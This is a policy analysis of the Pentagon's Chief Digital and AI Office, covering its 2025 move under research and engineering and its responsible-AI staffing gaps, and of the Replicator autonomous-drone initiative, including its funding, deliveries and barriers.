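### What the CDAO said it could do

Radha Plumb, the CDAO's second chief, described the office's job in an interview with Allen at a July 2024 CSIS event, *AI Transformation at the DOD*. She said the CDAO would write policy, run shared platforms, and spend money to speed up a few urgent projects. It would usually leave the choice of applications to organizations closer to the users. She expected private companies to produce most of the new ideas, and said the services held "the bulk of our infrastructure and investment." She did not claim that her office could make the services adopt AI.

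One of the shared platforms was SUNet, a development environment where companies could try their AI on unclassified Pentagon data. Allen said that when he worked in the department, outside developers struggled to get access to any Pentagon data. Another project, Alpha-1, would give developers of autonomous systems labeled data, computing power and help with testing. Plumb hoped that taking one kind of system through the whole process would make the process faster for the next.

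Allen asked whether this was enough money. The CDAO had requested about $650 million for research and development in fiscal year 2025, including $150 million for the kind of support Alpha-1 offered, in a department that spends more than $800 billion a year. Plumb called the infrastructure funding "seed money." The CDAO would pay at first, and if the services and commands found the tools useful, they would share the cost of expanding them.

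This was close to the shared infrastructure that Allen had asked Congress to fund, and it avoided making the services pay for something they had never seen. But the services could stop the expansion by declining to contribute. A more senior AI chief could press them harder but would still need their money.

In their 2023 report, Senate appropriators worried that the Pentagon was spreading the authority to buy equipment among too many central organizations, including the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology, and the research and engineering office. They thought decisions were usually faster and sounder when authority ran through each service's acquisition chief, close to the people who set requirements and use the equipment. They did not name the CDAO, but the same argument would apply to any central office that buys for the services.

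### The 2025 move under research and engineering

On August 14, 2025, Feinberg moved the CDAO from his own direct supervision to Michael's. He gave Michael 60 days to write a new AI strategy, three months to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter, and 120 days to recommend what to do with the Maven Smart System and the data platform Advana.

A defense official said the change would "deliver AI superiority from laboratory to battlefield" without adding layers of review, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet. In his memo, Feinberg also promised clearer responsibility for funding the big AI platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service. The argument was that a single leader could direct a technology from research to deployment, so that it would not have to pass between offices with different priorities.

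Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought moving the CDAO under R&D would signal to the force that AI "isn't a priority." He said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* that the move would have made more sense if the services were much further along in adopting AI. He also noted that Feinberg's memo did not mention the CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, which had helped the office test new tools and put them into use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, agreed that the move was risky and thought its success would depend on whether AI adoption in the services had enough momentum to continue without a powerful central office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) also warned that the demotion could put President Trump's AI plans at risk.

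A former official told Breaking Defense anonymously that it could make sense to treat AI as ordinary business, since every service now had its own AI organization. But the official said that placing the office under research seemed to conflict with the need to deploy existing technology quickly.

The critics could point to the DIU, which once reported to the research and engineering chief. Senior officials reportedly said this arrangement "impeded its influence." Congress responded in the defense authorization act for 2024 by requiring the DIU's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service called the CDAO's move "an effective demotion" and suggested that lawmakers could consider the same remedy. Instead, reforms in early 2026 gave Michael oversight of six innovation organizations, including the DIU and the CDAO. Mike Brown, a former head of the DIU, supported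 bringing them together. He said the Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom" and the result had become confusing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

Shanahan has written for CSIS, but he was giving his own opinion. CSIS appears not to have published a view on the CDAO's 2025 move or 2026 renaming. In their Maven paper, Mande and Allen describe Maven's transfer to the CDAO but don't say whether the office is in the right place.

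### The evidence from 2026

The CDAO's new leaders said the move had helped. Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy chief, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had made AI "more prominent" and freed the office from running its own business operations. The January 2026 AI strategy gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects." By May the office had launched one, GenAI.mil, which offers department staff commercial generative AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Another would put AI agents into command systems such as Maven.

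Mapes was defending his own office, and a list of projects does not show that the reorganization caused them. But seven months after the CDAO's supposed demotion, it had also gained control of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's most prominent AI program. This is reasonable evidence that Pentagon leaders had not lost interest in AI. The CDAO might not keep Maven, though, because Feinberg also told Michael to consider a new program office for command-and-control systems as its permanent home.

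The office did less well at supervising the responsible use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the CDAO's work on "Responsible AI." This is the Pentagon's term for its effort to keep AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. The military services and agencies do much of the work, while the CDAO provides guidance and brings them together to solve problems.

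As of February 2026, the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI positions, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By the CDAO's count, the department then had 378 uses of AI. CDAO officials told GAO that the council for coordinating this work had not met from late 2024 until August 2025 because they had prioritized other tasks, including a guide to generative AI. Officials from four Pentagon organizations said the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from others while it designed its own oversight. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations that the CDAO address the staffing problem and define the council's duties and how often it should meet.

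The CDAO's problems began before its demotion, so the demotion alone does not explain them. The council stopped meeting while the CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary, and started again in the month the office lost that direct line. MeriTalk noted that senior leaders and technical staff had also been leaving since the start of Trump's second term, months before the move. Michael's office did not quickly fill the vacancies after the move. Direct access to the deputy secretary may help an AI office win disputes with the services, but it did not ensure that the CDAO kept the council meeting.

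In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and in November the CDAO changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who had become its chief by March 2026, said existing programs would continue without interruption. The order did not change the laws that govern AI.

Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the office also redesigned its website and removed basic information about its priorities and structure. An organization chart from February 2025 shows the CDAO's branches for acquisition, business platforms and work with the commands. By late November 2026, the site's leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Maven Smart System's program director had left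 that post and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, said this "isn't a minor detail," because companies, Congress and military users need to know who is accountable for the system.

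## Replicator as a test of the diagnosis

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, although no one had yet chosen the systems. They would be attritable, meaning cheap enough to lose in combat. Hicks wanted them to be "small, smart, cheap, and many," according to TWZ's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

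Her military reason was China's advantage in mass, which she described as "more ships, more missiles, more people" (The Japan Times, 2023). With many cheap systems, the United States would depend less on a few expensive ships and aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that an enemy might also have to fire an interceptor missile that cost far more than the drone it destroyed.

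Hicks also wanted to prove that the Pentagon could take a new technology from prototype to mass production quickly in peacetime. In their 2026 history, Hicks and Sherman write that her adviser Joy Shanaberger proposed focusing senior leaders on one ambitious project, because earlier efforts to fix the whole system had moved slowly. They chose drones partly because the services had resisted them for decades. The Navy, for example, had planned a carrier-based drone for surveillance and strikes but ended up with a refueling tanker.

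Some outsiders doubted that the plan could work. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing that October that the acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in very limited circumstances.

### How Replicator worked

Hicks did not create a new office or a separate budget line. The military services nominated and bought systems, and the combatant commands worked out how to use them. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) coordinated the work. A steering group led by Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met every quarter to settle disputes and remove obstacles. Doug Beck, DIU's director, led a lower-level group that met about once a month.

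Hicks had a precedent for a more centralized design in the special task force that Robert Gates, an earlier defense secretary, used to get surveillance equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan. Hicks and Sherman write that such task forces brought little lasting change to the services' own buying offices. Senate appropriators also preferred to leave purchases to the services.

Senior officials across the department agreed to the steering group's charter before the announcement, but the charter did not mention drones or the name Replicator. Hicks shared those details with only a few people so that other offices could not delay or weaken the plan. Some officials complained afterward.

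The main time savings came from running approvals in parallel. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a service each confirm in turn that a system meets a military need, passing a memo from office to office. Altogether, setting needs and choosing systems can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials from all three joined a secure call and confirmed this together. Meanwhile, other teams checked how many units factories could build, which existing contracts the Pentagon could use, and where the money would come from.

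Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and troops received the first deliveries in May 2024, about nine months after her speech. This speed was possible because some of the systems already existed. One was the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Ukraine was already using Switchblades. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-ranking official, recalled at a Brookings Institution event (*Replicator and Beyond*, 2025) that companies were probably still making them in single digits when Replicator began. Her account suggests that the early deliveries are better evidence of faster production than of faster development.

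Running the steps in parallel also had a drawback. Kumar said it required more handoffs between teams that would never have met if they had worked in sequence.

### Where the money came from

Hicks planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. She expected to find the first $500 million in existing budgets or by reprogramming, which means moving money from one purpose to another. Reprogramming larger sums usually requires Congress's approval. The second $500 million would be in the budget request for fiscal year 2025.

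Congress then passed the 2024 defense budget six months late. While waiting for it, the Pentagon asked to reprogram $300 million from fiscal year 2023, taking it from programs that were spending more slowly than planned. The previous summer, Senate appropriators had criticized requests for more budget flexibility, but they helped with this one. According to Hicks and Sherman, the appropriators canceled the funds the Pentagon had offered and put the money into the 2024 bill, so Replicator did not have to wait for four committees to review the transfer. In the bill, Congress acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, though Hicks and Sherman say the true total was higher. The Pentagon and Congress agreed not to identify the budget lines that held the money, because naming them would have revealed what kinds of systems Replicator was buying first.

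The second year was worse because Congress never passed a regular defense budget for 2025 and extended the previous year's funding for the whole year. A separate spending law in July 2025 included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman think filled the gap, but by then the deadline was less than two months away. The delay probably contributed to Replicator's slow deliveries, but no public account shows how much.

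DIU's own budget helped. Congress gave it $983 million for 2024, some of it "colorless," meaning DIU could spend it on either research or production. Kumar called this "super helpful." Hicks approved a second group of systems in the summer of 2024, and for these she made the services and other sponsors find their own money for everything except shared software. They kept nominating systems anyway, which is better evidence of demand than their willingness to accept systems someone else had paid for.

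### What CSIS said about Replicator

CSIS has said little publicly about Replicator, and much of that dates from the weeks after the announcement. Gregory Allen discussed the initiative in an 18-minute CSIS podcast, *AI and Autonomous-Powered U.S. Military* (2023), whose summary describes it as an attempt to overcome China's industrial advantages. Radha Plumb also spoke about Replicator at a CSIS webinar, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon bets on advanced autonomous solutions to match Chinese military capabilities*, but she was then a senior Pentagon acquisition official explaining her own department's program. The Cipher Brief's *DoD's Replicator Drone Concept Builds on Lessons Learned in Ukraine* draws on interviews with Shaan Shaikh of CSIS's Missile Defense Project and an MIT researcher formerly at RAND.

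CSIS has continued to study how the Pentagon buys technology, including in *Innovation to Deployment* (2026), but it appears not to have published a full assessment of Replicator's results. Hicks used existing programs and reprogrammed money rather than the new program of record that Gregory Allen suggested for such systems in late 2023, because she wanted results before a new program could get through the budget process.

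### What the Pentagon delivered

The most useful public account of deliveries comes from T.S. Allen (not the CSIS author), an Army officer who directed Replicator's original drone effort at DIU. He told a Brookings audience in August 2025 that the military had received hundreds of drones by the time he left, about two months earlier. Thousands more, he said, were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line."

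The Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. It cited one former defense official and appears to have relied on the same Brookings event, so its report is not a separate count. By contrast, DIU reported that it was on track as of August 2025, according to *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center. The center later published Hicks and Sherman's history.

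On the public evidence, Replicator missed its deadline, probably by a wide margin, though its secrecy makes this hard to confirm. T.S. Allen considered the result "mission accomplished," but that judgment counted drones on order, and Hicks had promised to field thousands of systems. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write that they do not know whether Replicator met the goal on time, and that it may have done so since.

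Some of the drones were useful but needed work. T.S. Allen described a visit from the commander of an Army brigade that had owned no modern drones a year earlier. The commander had found in exercises that Replicator's drones were among his most lethal weapons, but his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

When the two years ended, DIU was still testing the software commanders needed to direct many drones of different types. "They're blowing up some boats," Kumar said of the tests, which she regarded as a normal part of taking risks. She also said the technology becomes much more complex once a group exceeds about 30 systems. Replicator could therefore deliver many drones without giving commanders a way to use them as one force.

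It is also unclear how well the drones suit a war with China. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether they could fly far enough for the Pacific or cope with its weather, and the Pentagon's inspector general began examining these issues in July 2024. The brigade commander had shown his drones to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in Poland, far from the region Hicks had cited to justify the initiative. T.S. Allen expected Replicator to matter most at sea, where he thought the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of unmanned surface vessels by the late 2020s.

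### Whether the Pentagon's buying habits changed

According to WTMA's *Trump pushes massive drone surge despite Replicator issues* (2025), supporters say the number of drones matters less than the change in how the military buys weapons. Some evidence supports this view. By November 2024, the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and given awards to more than 30, three-quarters of which were not traditional defense contractors. T.S. Allen said the Navy had used DIU's method for soliciting commercial technology to buy unmanned vessels and the software to coordinate them. He expected the services to run the equivalent of five or six more Replicators without DIU's staff or close attention from the deputy secretary.

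Replicator was not the only cause of this interest. The war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do, and the Trump administration issued its own order to expand drone purchases in July 2025. Most of the people who credit Replicator with the change also worked on it.

A second project, Replicator 2, offers a partial test. Hicks had designed Replicator as a process that the Pentagon could repeat, and in September 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose defense against small drones as the next problem. The Pentagon announced the first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months later, whereas the original project had made its first deliveries in about nine. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a change of administration and a reorganization interrupted Replicator 2, but a process that depends on the same leaders staying in office is hard to repeat.

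### Dissolved or still alive

Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon dissolved Replicator in 2025, and both sides are partly right. DIU's two-year effort ended, but responsibility for the original drone project moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new organization under Special Operations Command. Hicks and Sherman cite a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that the move was partly due to delays. Hegseth had already transferred Replicator 2's resources to another new organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones.

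The drones and the plans for using them outlasted DIU's role. In December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said of Replicator, "It's alive." He said his forces were exercising with it and had recently made even greater progress. Paparo was in a good position to know, since his command was the main customer, but he did not say how many systems were involved.

Funding has grown much faster than public evidence of results. The Pentagon has since requested about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, more than 50 times what Hicks planned to spend on Replicator over two years. In November 2025, the Army secretary said the service aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. These plans suggest that Pentagon leaders accepted Hicks's case for large numbers of cheap systems, even though they replaced the organization she had used to pursue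 them.

### The barriers Gregory Allen had identified

Replicator's experience supports much of Gregory Allen's diagnosis, and data is the clearest example. Even with the deputy secretary's backing, T.S. Allen's team had to spend about six months gathering test results and operational data from across the department before DIU could develop autonomy software. T.S. Allen said the Pentagon had more data than anyone else in the world, "but it's not in one place."

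Replicator solved some funding problems but not others. It involved the services from the beginning, which avoided Task Force 59's lack of a buyer. Its colorless funds let DIU move from research to production without a new approval. But late budgets caused the kind of trouble Gregory Allen had described.

Replicator left its shared software without a permanent owner. Each service can maintain its own drones, but no single service owns the control software that works across all of them. Kumar said the department still had to work out who would own and maintain it in the long term. Gregory Allen hoped more programs of record would fill this gap.

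David Berger, a retired head of the Marine Corps, told the Brookings audience that troops should get a "60% solution" and report what works. The brigade's long list of faults shows the value of giving equipment to users early, as he had recommended, but T.S. Allen said the Army and DIU were still working through the list that August.

Skilled staff were also scarce, although accounts of Replicator emphasize the shortage of managers more than the shortage of AI experts that worried Gregory Allen. T.S. Allen called the program managers' talent "really unique" and said the department had few people like them who were willing to build new processes.

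There is less public evidence about permission to run software on Pentagon networks. Kumar said many small suppliers had no cybersecurity framework, so her team had to bring officials together to create one. Her account relates to the approval delays Gregory Allen described, but it does not show whether Replicator shortened them.

Kumar thought Hicks saw the Pentagon's innovation problem as more a matter of culture than of authority or budgets. The parallel approvals support that view, since officials saved months without waiting for Congress to change the law. But the late budgets and the usefulness of colorless money show that the rules also mattered.

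### Barriers he had not emphasized

Replicator also needed an unusual amount of attention from senior leaders. Hicks received written updates every week, and she and Grady could overrule objections that would have stopped an ordinary program. When someone asked at Brookings whether the Pentagon could run 50 Replicators at once, T.S. Allen answered that the deputy secretary would not have time to direct them all. Gregory Allen's six inputs describe what a program manager needs but offer less guidance for cases where several offices can each block a project and only a few officials can overrule them.

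Secrecy was another problem. Hicks withheld most details to keep them from China, but companies wanted to show investors that they had Pentagon business, and some members of Congress said they struggled to get information. The rules on what to keep secret were not ready until the spring of 2024, because DIU had no authority to classify information and another Pentagon office had to write them. Hicks and Sherman concede that they should have expected this, and that explaining the budget earlier might have prevented some criticism.

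The Belfer Center study notes that the services must also adjust training, organization and facilities before troops can make full use of new systems. Berger added that training bases need their own drones, sometimes before units overseas do, so that troops do not see the equipment for the first time in the field. Planners who count only deliveries to combat units will underestimate how many drones are needed and how long it takes to use them well.

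Manufacturing was the most important barrier missing from Gregory Allen's list. His paper was mostly about software, which is easy to copy, but each drone has to be built. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned days after the announcement that the existing network of technology companies could not reach the necessary scale by itself. In *For Replicator to Work, the Pentagon Needs to Directly Help with Production* (2023), CNAS expected particular difficulty with systems for the Pacific that had little commercial market.

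Later events support this warning. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600, reported production and supply problems in early 2025 after high winds and wildfires in Southern California. Kumar said American drones often cost $150,000 to $200,000, while the Pentagon needed some for $10,000 to $50,000. T.S. Allen said many battery suppliers depended on foreign minerals, and that almost all processing of critical minerals took place in China and Malaysia. Kumar thought Replicator had been too small to test these supply chains properly, and that orders for hundreds of thousands of drones would expose weaknesses that its first few thousand had not.
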